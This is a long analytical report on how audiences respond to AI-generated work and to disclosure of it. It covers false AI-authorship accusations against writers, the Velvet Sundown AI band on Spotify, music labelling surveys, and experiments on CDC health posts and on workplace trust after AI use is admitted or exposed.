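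In July 2026, Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in Texas, lost a book deal worth more than $2 million after an editor accused him of using AI for parts of a crime novel, KWBU's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) reports. Falade offered time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). His agents still withdrew the manuscript, saying they could no longer substantiate what he had told them about AI and indicating that parts of his account had changed.

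A detailed file history, which records when each passage appeared and how the author revised it, is probably the most persuasive evidence a writer can offer. Text written over weeks, with false starts and deletions, looks different from a chapter pasted in all at once. A dishonest author could still retype a chatbot's output, and an honest author may write by hand or paste from another program. Karr and colleagues recommend considering drafts and revision histories together with any disclosed AI use and the author's explanation of the work.

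Many honest writers keep no record of their process. Alpert asked whether writers should now spend extra time documenting it in case they have to defend it. First-time novelists hoping for a large advance probably should, since saving every version takes little effort and nobody can recreate a file history afterwards.

### Who comes under false suspicion

People mistake human writing for AI far more often than the best detectors do. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, about half of them AI-generated. GPTZero classified as AI only 68% of the essays that the officers thought were probably AI-generated. If GPTZero was right, nearly a third of their suspicions were wrong. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for writing quality and for whether AI had written the essay. An honest applicant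 can therefore lose marks without being accused or having a chance to respond.

*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) reports three online experiments in which people judged writing by fictitious freelancers. Suspicion of AI use lowered ratings and the chance of being hired for everyone. There is less evidence that some groups attract more suspicion than others, though the experiments gave some support for the idea that suspicion harms certain demographic groups more.

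In 2025 GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants, compared with 39% of domestic applicants. Isley and colleagues attribute the gap to greater use of AI, not to the detector's errors. But an admissions officer who knows these figures could easily start to doubt every international applicant who writes polished English.

Subject matter could also affect how often detectors flag a text. Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology abstracts that Karr and colleagues tested but 2% of those in chemistry, and the researchers suggest that detectors treat the fields unevenly. However, Pangram flagged none of their 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so the field's usual style does not seem to trigger it. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do when they write abstracts.

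### An apology without a name

On 3 December 2026 a small literary magazine published an apology for running AI-generated work but did not name the contributor, who denies using AI. The Martello Journal's *We Got Hosed* (2026) explains that an anonymous email had accused the contributor three days earlier, citing an analysis of other, prize-winning work. The editors then ran the published piece through Pangram and Winston, and both gave it a 100% probability of being AI-generated. They also tested human writing to check that the detectors were not flagging everything. The contributor had no notes or drafts to show and suggested that a grammar checker might be responsible.

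The editors argue that two detectors with tiny advertised error rates are astronomically unlikely to keep making the same mistake. This overstates the case, because both detectors may respond to the same features of a writer's style. The editors' evidence is still stronger than a single score, and they admit they are not experts and cannot be entirely certain.

They said they withheld the contributor's name because of that uncertainty and the possible damage to the person's career. They also refused the contributor's request to take the piece down, partly because their guidelines had not prohibited AI. O'Connor Mertens, by contrast, lost her agent within a day, and her name soon appeared in a public newsletter.

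Anonymity also has drawbacks. The editors identified the issue but not the piece, so readers may now suspect any of the other writers in it, and they can't judge the evidence for themselves.

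## The Velvet Sundown: an AI band on Spotify

Unlike the accused writers, the people behind the Velvet Sundown, a supposed 1970s-style rock band, admitted using AI. They did so a month after the band's first album came out. Spotify also shows how many people have recently played an artist, which gives a rough record of the band's audience before and after the news.

The band released *Floating on Echoes* on 5 June 2025 and *Dust and Silence* on 20 June. The four members named on its Spotify profile did not exist. They included "vocalist and mellotron sorcerer Gabe Farrow", according to The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown’s AI saga is 2025’s weirdest music story* (2025).

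Listeners were the first to ask questions about the band. According to Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown*, the songs had appeared in their Discover Weekly, a playlist Spotify generates for each user, and they found almost nothing when they looked the band up. A Reddit post about it went viral on 24 June, and the press covered the story within days.

As with the Sydney radio host, the missing biography was the first clue. Reporters then pointed to the unnaturally vivid colours and improbable shadows in the band's pictures, and to thin percussion typical of the song generator Suno (Louder's *There's a band with more than half a million monthly listeners*). TechRadar's *Spotify’s latest breakout band The Velvet Sundown appears to be AI-generated* noted that the singer's voice changed slightly from track to track. A new human band could have little online history and use AI artwork, so these clues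 were suggestive at most. Better evidence came from the streaming service Deezer, whose detection software looks for traces of AI in the recording itself. Deezer warned on its page for *Dust and Silence* that AI might have created some of the tracks.

### A fake denial and a fake confession

On 29 June an outsider who uses the name Andrew Frelon began posting on X as the band, attacking journalists for a "lazy, baseless theory" and describing "long, sweaty nights in a cramped bungalow in California". ChatGPT wrote the angry posts for him, according to a confession republished in Webworm's *Rolling Stone Gets Hoaxed About a Hoax*. Stereogum (2025) reported the denial and thought it probably genuine because the account dated from March, but Frelon had renamed an old profile. The band's real X account was newer, so his looked more established.

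Frelon then started giving interviews. On 2 July Rolling Stone quoted him as saying that the band had used Suno and that the project was an "art hoax". The band disowned him, and on 3 July he admitted he had nothing to do with it. He says very few of the journalists who contacted him asked why the band's Spotify page linked to a different X account. Frelon is not a reliable source, but Rolling Stone changed its headline, and Stereogum's *Spokesman For Fake Band The Velvet Sundown Admits He Is A Fake* corrected the story the next day.

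It is harder to establish what the band's real makers said about AI before they admitted using it. MusicRadar's *This is humans versus machines, and today, the humans are rising* says that they rejected Frelon's claims and called the band "a multidisciplinary artistic project", which left open whether they had used AI. On 5 July according to The Fader, or 3 July according to Berklee, they described it as "a synthetic music project guided by human creative direction" and said AI had helped to compose, voice and illustrate it. Their statement added, "This isn't a trick – it's a mirror," according to American Songwriter's *Viral Indie Rock Band With Over 1 Million Monthly Spotify Listeners*.

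The makers did not apologise, and they do not seem to have named themselves or their software. Suno is still a reasonable guess for the software, but only Frelon claimed to confirm it.

### The audience before and after

Spotify's "monthly listeners" figure is the number of accounts that have played an artist at least once in the past 28 days. The counts below come from Stereogum, a trade article reposted by Radio X (2025), Times of San Diego's *The Velvet Sundown* (2025) and a university blog post by Andrés Azcoitia (2025).

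| Date in 2025 | Monthly listeners | Stage of the affair |
|---|---|---|
| About 24 June | 300,000 | Reddit post goes viral |
| 30 June | Over 550,000 | Press coverage and fake denial |
| Second week of July | 1.3 million | Just after the admission |
| 26 July | Nearly 1.5 million | Third album out |
| 18 September | 400,000 | Eleven weeks after the admission |

Weekly plays rose even faster, reaching 2.59 million in the week to 3 July, up 399% from about 520,000 the week before, according to Radio X, citing the data company Luminate. The rise came before the admission, while people were still arguing about whether the band was real.

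The table's figures can't show whether listeners minded at first that the band was AI, or whether they later lost interest or trust. Many people played a song in July because they had read about an AI band and wanted to hear it. These newcomers would have hidden the loss of the original listeners, even if all 300,000 had left in disgust. Anyone who tried one song on 10 July and never returned would have dropped out of the count by early August, so a steep fall was likely whatever people thought of the band.

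Playlists complicate the figures further, because a person can hear a song without choosing it. Owsinski (2025) reports in *It's Sad, But This AI-Generated Band Will Make Some Musicians Give Up* that the band had only 1,500 followers when it had 325,000 monthly listeners. That is fewer than one follower per 200 listeners, so most of the early audience probably had no attachment to the band for exposure to damage. AAA Backstage (2025) repeats a report by Music Ally that most of the band's playlist placements came from four Spotify accounts. If one of those accounts had dropped the songs, the audience could have shrunk without any listener changing their mind about the band.

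Some of the plays may have been automated. Frelon says he and a friend once bought automated plays for their own AI band, and that these seemed to prompt Spotify's algorithm to recommend the band to real users. Nobody has shown that the Velvet Sundown's makers did this, but the practice is common with AI music. Deezer (2025) estimated that up to 70% of the plays of fully AI-generated tracks on its service were fraudulent.

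To measure a change in trust, Spotify would have to check whether people who played the band before 24 June skipped, saved or searched for its songs afterwards. It has the data but does not seem to have published this analysis.

### What listeners can hear and what they want to know

Deezer and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries in October 2025. Participants heard three rock tracks and had to say which, if any, were fully AI-generated. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that two were, and that the third was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Deezer announced that 97% of people couldn't tell the difference.

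That headline exaggerates what the test can show. O'Brien points out in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that a participant who got two tracks right still counted as failing. Random guessing would get all three right 12.5% of the time, yet only 3% of participants did. People who merely couldn't hear a difference should have done better. Many probably assumed that most music is human, or found one of the tracks misleading. O'Brien played the same tracks to ten people, who were right in 43% of their individual judgments. Several thought one AI song was so obviously artificial that it must be a trap, so they answered that it was real.

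A test with far more songs gives a better idea of how well people can recognize AI music. Researchers paired Suno songs that users had posted on Reddit with human-made songs. When the two songs in a pair weren't matched for style, participants picked out the AI one 53% of the time, Scientific American reports. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, and similar to the results for text.

Deezer has a commercial interest in these findings. It promotes its detection tool in the same press release, has applied for two patents on the technology, and was then the only streaming service to tag AI music. This interest may have influenced which questions Ipsos asked and how Deezer presented the answers, though it doesn't make the survey wrong.

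The second survey, described in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), again found that 80% of people wanted labels on AI music, this time including music made only partly with AI. Among streaming users, 72% wanted to know when a service recommended fully AI-generated music, but only 41% wanted to filter it out. Sixty-one percent said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity, which fits what happened to the Velvet Sundown in July 2025. Many people who want labels may therefore not use them to avoid AI music.

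Wendel also reports that 74% of streaming users believed their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, while 57% of the people who joined Deezer from other services in October had at least one such track. The gap is less striking than it looks, because the figures describe different groups and one AI-generated track among thousands counts the same as a whole library of them.

In the United States, the share of people who see AI as a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points in a year, to 37%. Luminate, which does not run a streaming service, found a similar trend. Its measure of net interest in AI music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). A negative figure means that more people are uncomfortable with AI music than comfortable with it. About a third were indifferent.

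### Experiments with labels on music

There seems to be no published experiment in which people rated a song, learned that AI made it, and then rated it again. The closest experiments compare groups who heard music under different labels, so they measure a disclosure penalty but not an exposure penalty.

*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) reports an experiment with 178 listeners in three groups. Average liking was 2.87 among those told that the music was AI-generated, 2.89 among those told nothing, and 3.15 among those told that it came from soundtracks. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. The soundtrack label raised liking by about 0.4 of a standard deviation over either of the other groups, a modest effect that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.037 across the three groups). Ratings of emotional intensity did not differ detectably.

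This resembles the radio experiment in which listeners gave a voice extra credit once they learned it was human. But if people assume that unlabelled music is made by humans, the group that was told nothing should have liked the music as much as the soundtrack group did. Perhaps "soundtrack" suggested a professional composer or a film, not just a human.

In a second experiment, people chose between AI and human tracks with correct labels, wrong labels or none. Of 34 participants who preferred a calm AI track, 32 believed that a person had composed it, according to *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025). They may have liked the track because they thought a person had made it, or they may equally have assumed that a person had made anything they liked. Nobody in this comparison learned the truth and chose again.

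### How streaming services mark AI music

A streaming service can test each recording itself or rely on the supplier to declare the use of AI. Deezer uses software to look for signatures that generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the audio. Since June 2025 it has tagged the tracks it identifies as fully AI-generated, and it also keeps them out of editorial playlists and algorithmic recommendations. Testing catches suppliers who would never declare their use of AI, but a new generator may leave traces that the software can't recognize, and a human musician whose track was wrongly tagged would lose listeners. Deezer's head of research told O'Brien that songs that mix human and AI parts are a grey area.

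Artists' declarations can describe songs made partly with AI much better, since a musician knows whether AI wrote the lyrics or only helped with the mixing. Spotify preferred this approach in 2025, and its AI Credits let artists say how they used AI in a song. The Velvet Sundown shows the weakness of relying on artists to disclose, because its makers had invented four musicians and were unlikely to volunteer that they had used AI.

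In August 2026 Spotify announced an "AI Persona" label for artist profiles. Artists can apply it to their own profiles, and Spotify also looks for undeclared profiles with photorealistic AI-generated identities, according to Carman's *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* (2026). Users can report suspicious profiles, and artists can appeal. PPC Land reports that the labels were due to appear from mid-September and that tapping one shows whether the artist or Spotify applied it. Spotify reviews profiles above a certain audience size first. It does not include songs by AI Personas in its suggested playlists unless a listener opts in.

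The Velvet Sundown fits this label exactly, and under these rules Discover Weekly should not have recommended its songs to people who hadn't asked for AI music. But Spotify (2026) says the badge "is about the artist's public identity, not about how the music was made", so a real person who releases wholly AI-generated songs under their own name would not get one. Apple Music instead labels music in which AI played a material role, according to Absolute Label Services' *How Spotify & Apple Music Are Increasing AI Transparency* (2026).

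These systems still miss popular songs. According to Houghton's *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (2026), a major record label's leaked report found unlabelled AI tracks with millions of plays on Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube. Record companies compete with AI music, so they have their own reasons to publicise such failures. Deezer was receiving 90,000 AI tracks a day by July 2026, more than half of its new uploads, according to BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere*. However, AI songs made up less than 3% of plays on Deezer in the spring.

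### Music fans and news readers

It is reasonable to expect music audiences to be more forgiving than news readers, because learning that AI made a song doesn't change how it sounds, whereas learning that AI wrote a news article raises doubts about its facts. Phillip Lybrand, who made an album of pop-punk songs with Udio under the name Hoverborg, said in the article on Radio X that it sold better after he revealed its origin and that only one buyer asked for a refund. This is one musician's account of a small release, and he may have earned some goodwill by revealing the origin himself.

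Acts that are open about using AI have also found buyers. Breaking Rust topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads in November 2025, although Luminate's *2025 Year-End Music Report* notes that this took only 2,500 sales. Most of its audience may not mind AI, so its success doesn't show how other fans would react to being deceived.

Fans could be less forgiving than newspaper readers because they are attached to a performer. In the 2026 Deezer survey, 54% of respondents said it would be unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement. But comparing The Velvet Sundown with the documented newspaper cases cannot show whether fans are less forgiving, because the band had hardly any long-standing fans and the newspaper cases lack measures of trust from before and after.

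An experiment could test whether people react differently to undisclosed AI use in music and in news. Researchers would have people follow either a musician or a news writer for several weeks, then tell half of each group that AI had made the work. They would ask everyone the same questions about honesty and count who came back for the next song or article. The articles would have to be free of factual errors, or news readers might be reacting to those instead of the AI use.

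Spotify's new badges offer an easier test, since the company knows when each one appeared and who was already listening. Total plays would be misleading because Spotify, by default, stops recommending an artist when it adds a badge. Plays that existing fans start themselves, by searching for the artist or opening a saved song, would be a fairer measure.

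## An experiment: health posts revealed afterwards as AI-made

*The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, measured how far trust falls when someone else reveals that a work is AI-made, which none of the music studies did. The experiment used social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main public health agency in the United States. In December 2024 the researchers recruited 1,500 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

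Each participant saw four posts, on melanoma, strep throat, antibiotics and hearing loss, formatted as Facebook, Instagram or LinkedIn posts. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group saw no mention of AI, and another saw a badge and caption denying that the CDC had used it. The third group's badge and caption read "This message was edited by AI", and the fourth's read "This message was generated by AI". The last group saw the posts without labels and read only afterwards that, according to recent news reports, the CDC had been using generative AI for posts like these and had decided not to disclose it.

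The posts actually came from the CDC's Instagram account and, as far as the researchers knew, were made without AI. The AI labels were therefore false, and the news reports were presumably invented too. Because everyone saw the same posts, any difference between the groups comes from what the researchers told them. But the experiment can't show how people react to posts that AI really made, which might be better or worse than the CDC's.

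After each post, participants rated its credibility, answered two multiple-choice questions about its content, and could click on a link to learn more. They rated the CDC only at the end, after the late group had heard about the concealment. The experiment therefore measures how learning about the concealment affects trust in the CDC, but not whether it also changes people's minds about posts they have already read.

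### What the labels did to the posts

Disclosing up front that the posts were AI-made lowered message credibility from 6.19 to 6.01 on a seven-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. People still found the labelled posts highly credible.

The CDC fared no better when its posts were described as "edited by AI" than as "generated by AI". The estimated penalties were 0.20 and 0.16, a difference well within chance. Wording may matter more for news. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment in which people found "AI-assisted" articles more credible than "AI-generated" ones.

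Denying the use of AI was not clearly better for credibility than leaving it unmentioned. Message credibility was 0.16 higher for posts that did not mention AI, and 0.23 higher for posts with a denial, than for posts labelled as AI. The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Long and colleagues take this as a sign that people do not suspect AI unless someone brings it up, since a denial can only reassure a reader who has doubts.

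That would fit what Zhu and Molnar found with their imaginary emails, but the evidence here is weaker. The calculation used to estimate readers' suspicion of those emails gives about 30% for the CDC posts (0.07 ÷ 0.23), but the margin of error includes zero. The calculation also assumes that people believed the denial. And because humans had made the posts, anyone who suspected nothing was right, so the result doesn't show that people would overlook AI in posts that really contained it.

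### What happened to trust in the CDC

The table shows the researchers' model estimates of average ratings out of seven. All the groups that had seen no AI label when they rated the posts share one estimate for message credibility.

| What participants learned about AI | Message credibility | Trust in the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or a denial | 6.19 | 5.62 |
| AI label on each post | 6.01 | 5.61 |
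| News of concealed AI use, after the posts | 6.19 (before the news) | 5.11 |

The late reveal reduced trust in the CDC by 0.50 points more than early disclosure did, or about a third of a standard deviation. This is direct evidence that being found out later can damage trust more than disclosing AI use at the start. Even so, the late group's average trust was still well above the middle of the scale.

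Long and colleagues appear to contradict themselves about early disclosure. They report in their results that disclosure lowered trust in the CDC by 0.18, but write in their discussion that early disclosure had no effect on the source. The explanation is that the 0.18 combines everyone who heard about AI at any point, including the late group. When the researchers separated them, trust was 0.01 lower with early disclosure and 0.51 lower with the late reveal. If the three groups were equal in size, the average fall would be

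(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.51) / 3 ≈ 0.18

so nearly all of it comes from the late group. By coincidence, message credibility also fell by 0.18, which makes the two results easy to confuse.

Early disclosure may have had a small effect on trust, since the margin of error allows for anything from a fall of 0.17 points to a rise of 0.15. The researchers also measured how expert the CDC seemed, but they report only the combined figure, a fall of 0.19, which doesn't show whether early disclosure made the agency look less competent.

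Labeling the posts as AI-made seems to have protected the CDC's image without clearly improving it. People who saw the labels rated the agency as more transparent than people who were told afterwards did. But their ratings were only 0.11 points higher than those of people who saw no label or a denial, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Whether people learned 17% less

Long and colleagues write that people who saw an AI label up front knew 17% less of the posts' content. This overstates the result considerably, because the 17% refers to the odds of a correct answer, not to the number of correct answers. If p is the probability of answering correctly, the odds are p / (1 − p). The researchers' model gives a coefficient of −0.19 on a logarithmic scale, so disclosure multiplies the odds by

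e^(−0.19) ≈ 0.83

Participants answered an average of 6.32 of the eight questions correctly, or 79%, which corresponds to odds of about 3.8 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.83 gives about 3.1 to 1, or 76% correct. The loss is about three percentage points, or a quarter of one question. A 17% drop in the number of correct answers would have been about one question.

This conversion is approximate. The 79% is an average over all five groups, and the model also allows for differences between people and between questions, so the true fall is probably slightly smaller. The researchers describe the result as less information "retained", but the questions came straight after each post, so they tested what people had taken in rather than what they would remember a week later.

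A small loss could still matter for an agency that addresses a whole country. People who saw a similar badge denying AI use learned as much as those who saw no badge, so distraction doesn't seem to explain the loss.

The labels had no detectable effect on whether people clicked for more information. But participants clicked an average of only 0.31 times in four opportunities, and the estimate is so imprecise that a label could have halved or doubled the odds of a click.

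### Expectancy violation

Long and colleagues explain the fall in learning with expectancy violations theory. The communication researcher Judee Burgoon first proposed it in the late 1970s to explain how people react when someone stands too close or too far away. According to the theory, people expect others to behave in certain ways. When someone doesn't, they notice, judge whether the surprise is good or bad, and respond accordingly.

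People presumably expect health experts to write the CDC's posts. With an AI label, they find out otherwise before they have read much. If that disappoints them, they may expect less from the post, read it with less effort and learn less from it.

The theory fits the result, but it would also have fitted the opposite result. Long and colleagues had also considered that a good post from an AI might pleasantly surprise people and hold their attention, so they treated the effect on learning as an open question. They didn't measure what people expected or how carefully they read. They also discuss an explanation that doesn't involve surprise. Many people already believe that machines lack judgment and empathy, and may apply that belief to anything with an AI label.

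Expectancy violation could also explain why early disclosure affected the posts and the late reveal affected the CDC. People do not expect a post to be made with AI, and they expect a public agency to be honest about using it. Long and colleagues suggest that people perceive deliberate deception when a disclosure looks forced. That is plausible, but the researchers did not ask participants whether they felt deceived.

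### What the late reveal combined

The late group learned that the CDC had used AI, that it had chosen to conceal this, and that the press had found out. On their conference poster, Long and colleagues say this group was told that the agency "had been caught using AI without disclosure". People who saw the early labels learned only that the CDC had used AI. A critical news story can damage trust in an agency whatever its subject, so the 0.50 points cannot be attributed entirely to hidden AI.

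Another difference was that the labels referred to four posts, whereas the news reports described a general practice. The late group also rated the CDC just after hearing something bad about it, while the others had just answered questions about melanoma or hearing loss.

Two other experiments told participants about the AI only afterwards, without mentioning a scandal. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked 261 people in Japan to rate the imaginary author of a text. They then told participants what percentage of the text AI had supposedly written or edited, highlighted those sentences and asked the same questions again. Trust in the author generally fell, and it fell further as the percentage rose. The drop was larger for personal writing, such as a letter to a friend in hospital, than for factual descriptions.

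So a late reveal can reduce trust even without a news story or an accusation of concealment. Some readers may still have felt that the author had hidden the AI, since the text hadn't mentioned it. Asking the same questions again right after the reveal also suggests to readers that their answers should change. Readers knew these authors only from a single text, whereas most Americans already have an opinion of the CDC.

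The other experiment used a video about flavoured tobacco in which a synthetic voice described becoming addicted to vaping. Alber, Askay and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness and Tobacco Policy Messaging Among US Adults*, showed it to 500 people and only afterwards told some of them that the narrator was AI. Those who were told rated the speaker at 3.25 out of 5, compared with 3.60 among those who were not. The two groups rated the message's credibility at 4.03 and 4.19 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

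Here too, a late reveal hurt the source more clearly than the message. But the story was personal, so learning that the narrator was AI also suggested that the narrator had never been addicted. That makes the story more like the Sports Illustrated reviewer with an invented life outdoors than a health agency's post about strep throat.

A better version of the CDC experiment would have two more groups. One would learn afterwards that the agency used AI, with no mention of concealment or the press. The other would read a news report that the CDC had hidden something unrelated to AI, such as paying an advertising firm to write its posts. If that report damaged trust just as much, the use of AI would hardly matter to the loss of trust.

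### The choice between labelling and hiding

Long and colleagues present their results as a trade-off in which an agency makes its AI posts less credible if it labels them but risks its reputation if it hides the AI use. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports a similar risk in workplaces, where being exposed by someone else damages trust more than admitting AI use does.

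The CDC figures give a rough estimate of when hiding AI use would do less damage than labelling it. Labelling brings a certain loss of 0.18 points of message credibility, while hiding brings a loss of about 0.50 points of source trust if it is discovered. If a point on either scale mattered equally, hiding would do less damage on average whenever the chance of exposure was below 36% (0.18 ÷ 0.50). Hardly any of the undisclosed AI articles in American newspapers led to a public scandal, so by this calculation many publishers would do better to say nothing. Long and colleagues accept that silence may be the most effective short-term strategy where detection is not a concern, though they call it ethically questionable.

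But a label lowers the credibility of only one post, whereas distrust of the CDC could extend to its later warnings, including those written entirely by people. The chance of exposure also grows with every post, because staff and outsiders get more opportunities to reveal that the agency uses AI. An agency can avoid both losses by not using AI, which Long and colleagues recommend unless AI brings other benefits that make up for the damage.

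### Follow-up and replication

The researchers measured trust only once, in the same session as the reveal, so the experiment can't show whether the damage lasts. A follow-up would be difficult because researchers who invent a scandal about a real agency normally have to tell participants the truth before the session ends.

The team registered its hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. The study does not seem to have been published in a journal. Long lists it in *Presentations* as a paper and poster at an August 2025 conference in San Francisco. No exact replication is known.

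*Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025) reports a related experiment with 997 participants, which Long ran with a different team. Revealing concealed AI use afterwards again lowered the credibility of the source, and this time of the content too. AI bylines shown from the start had no significant effect on credibility. These results are preliminary, and the late reveal again combined AI use with concealment.

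It is not unusual for news to show no up-front penalty, as in that experiment. Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, found only ten studies of AI disclosure in journalism, and most showed no effect or one that depended on the circumstances. The 0.18-point penalty for the CDC's posts may therefore not apply to other kinds of content.

The idea that a label can affect a work without affecting the person behind it has better support. Long's *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* found in a third experiment, with 817 American adults, that people thought a picture was lower quality when it was labeled as AI-made, but on average they did not trust the person in it significantly less.

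The CDC's reputation has also changed since December 2024. By June 2026, 50% of American adults trusted its health recommendations, down from 77% in spring 2025, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026). A scandal over AI posts might do less damage now, because fewer people have trust to lose, or more, because it would confirm doubts many people already have.

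## Thirteen experiments on admitting AI use and being exposed

The health-post experiment concerned a single agency that most Americans already knew. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on the broader question of whether people lose trust in someone who admits using AI for their work. Disclosure lowered trust in every experiment, and exposure by someone else lowered it further.

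### Who lost trust, and how much

The experiments covered supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, creative workers and investment funds. The tasks ranged from routine emails and job applications to estimating tax refunds and designing advertisements, according to EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, an article by the researchers. Participants included students and members of the public, as well as legal analysts and hiring managers, who make such judgments in their jobs.

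The University of Arizona reports how much disclosure reduced trust for three of these roles. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that AI had helped with the grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Glessmer (2025) notes in a blog post about the paper that the students also trusted the professor less than one who had used a teaching assistant. Delegating the grading therefore doesn't fully explain their lower trust.

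These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where the rating scale starts and how much people's answers vary. A smaller follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026), gives more detail. It asked 94 Americans to imagine working for a warehouse company and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a fall of 15%, or just under half a standard deviation. Many people would consider a dismissal letter an especially cold use of AI, so the loss of trust may be larger than it would be for a routine memo.

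Schilke and Reimann define trust as willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another person's actions. In the follow-up, participants rated four statements, including one about giving the director an important task without being able to monitor the work. This is a stricter test than the usual measures of source trust, because a client could think a designer is honest and still not want to depend on one who uses AI.

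### What exposure adds

Several of the last five experiments examined whether the penalty depends on how AI use comes to light. People trusted someone who said nothing about using AI more than someone who disclosed it, and they trusted someone exposed by a third party least. Schilke told the University of Arizona that this holds whether the third party uses an AI detector or finds out some other way. Disclosing AI use reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

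People who keep quiet about using AI may later be exposed, and they look best only as long as nobody finds out. Schilke and Reimann (2025) warn in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that "the cover-up may be worse than the crime" and suggest that being upfront may be the better policy in the end.

Exposure probably does more damage because it reveals both the AI use and the concealment. A separate experiment helps to show how much each contributes. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a fictitious company that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. Some months later they fell ill, and the insurer paid less than they had expected. They then learned whether it had really used AI to calculate their coverage. These are the average ratings, out of seven:

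| What the insurer had claimed | What it had done | Attitude to the insurer | Intention to renew | Sense of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |
| AI | AI | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| AI | No AI | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| No AI | AI | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla emphasise the 1.27-point gap in attitude between the first and last rows, but that gap combines the effect of using AI with the effect of lying about it. Using AI openly lowered attitude towards the insurer by 0.90 points, and lying about it lowered attitude by another 0.37, about 30% of the total. Judging from the published averages and standard deviations, a difference of 0.37 would arise by chance about one time in twenty, so the evidence for an effect of lying is fairly weak. Intention to renew hardly differed between the insurer that admitted using AI and the one that had denied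 it.

The third row is harder to interpret, because an insurer that falsely boasted of using AI did as badly as one that really used it. Participants may have disliked the false claim, or any mention of AI by an insurer may have put them off.

The researchers attribute the harm from a false denial to a sense of betrayal, and their statistical analysis supports this. However, one of the five statements that measured betrayal was "I felt lied to", and these participants had just read that the insurer's claim was false, so agreeing with it may show only that they understood the story. The insurer also lied outright, whereas a publisher that runs AI text without a label usually says nothing about how it was made, which may seem less of a betrayal.

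### Legitimacy

Schilke and Reimann argue that admitting AI use lowers trust because it makes a person's conduct seem less legitimate, meaning less desirable, proper or appropriate in its setting. People expect a professor to grade essays and a manager to judge job applicants personally. Admitting that AI did some of this work draws attention to a departure from the norm. If the person seems willing to ignore one expectation, others may wonder what else that person will do and become more cautious about relying on them.

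Three of the original experiments tested this explanation. The follow-up divided legitimacy into typicality (whether this is how people normally do the job), commitment (whether the person is dedicated to it) and authenticity (whether the person is being genuine). Participants rated the managing director on all three before rating their trust.

The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between. Let a be the effect of disclosure on perceived commitment, and b the difference in trust that goes with one extra point of commitment among people who received the same information about AI. The effect that passes through commitment is a × b, and

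total effect = direct effect + a × b

In the follow-up, the estimated effect on trust through perceived commitment is −0.63, with a margin of error from −0.89 to −0.37. The same calculation gives −0.52 for authenticity and −0.37 for typicality. These effects overlap, since someone who seems less committed probably also seems less genuine, and adding them would give more than three times the actual fall in trust.

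The fall in trust attributed to lower perceived commitment is larger than the total fall of 0.43, so the direct effect must be about +0.20. This would mean that if two directors seemed equally committed, people would trust the one who admitted using AI slightly more. Perhaps people give some credit for honesty, but the loss of perceived commitment outweighs it. With only 94 participants, this is only a possibility.

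The follow-up provides good evidence that disclosure lowered trust and made the director seem less committed, because the researchers assigned disclosure at random. It provides weaker evidence that trust fell because the director seemed less committed. The researchers did not manipulate perceived commitment separately, and a person who distrusts the director for some other reason may give low ratings on every question. Schilke and Reimann propose that people first notice that AI use is unusual and only then question commitment and authenticity, but they accept that their design cannot establish this order. A replication that also measured perceived ability, goodwill and integrity produced the same pattern.

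They also asked 130 people about an acquaintance in human resources who had started using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was appropriate and explained them in writing. Some said the acquaintance was "taking the easy route" or that using AI was not common practice. The second answer partly repeats the prompt, because the questions had already defined one kind of legitimacy as whether something is seen as common practice. ChatGPT then scored the replies, and the researchers checked its work. The 54 people without concerns did not go on to the later questions, although their reasons could have shown when AI use seems legitimate.

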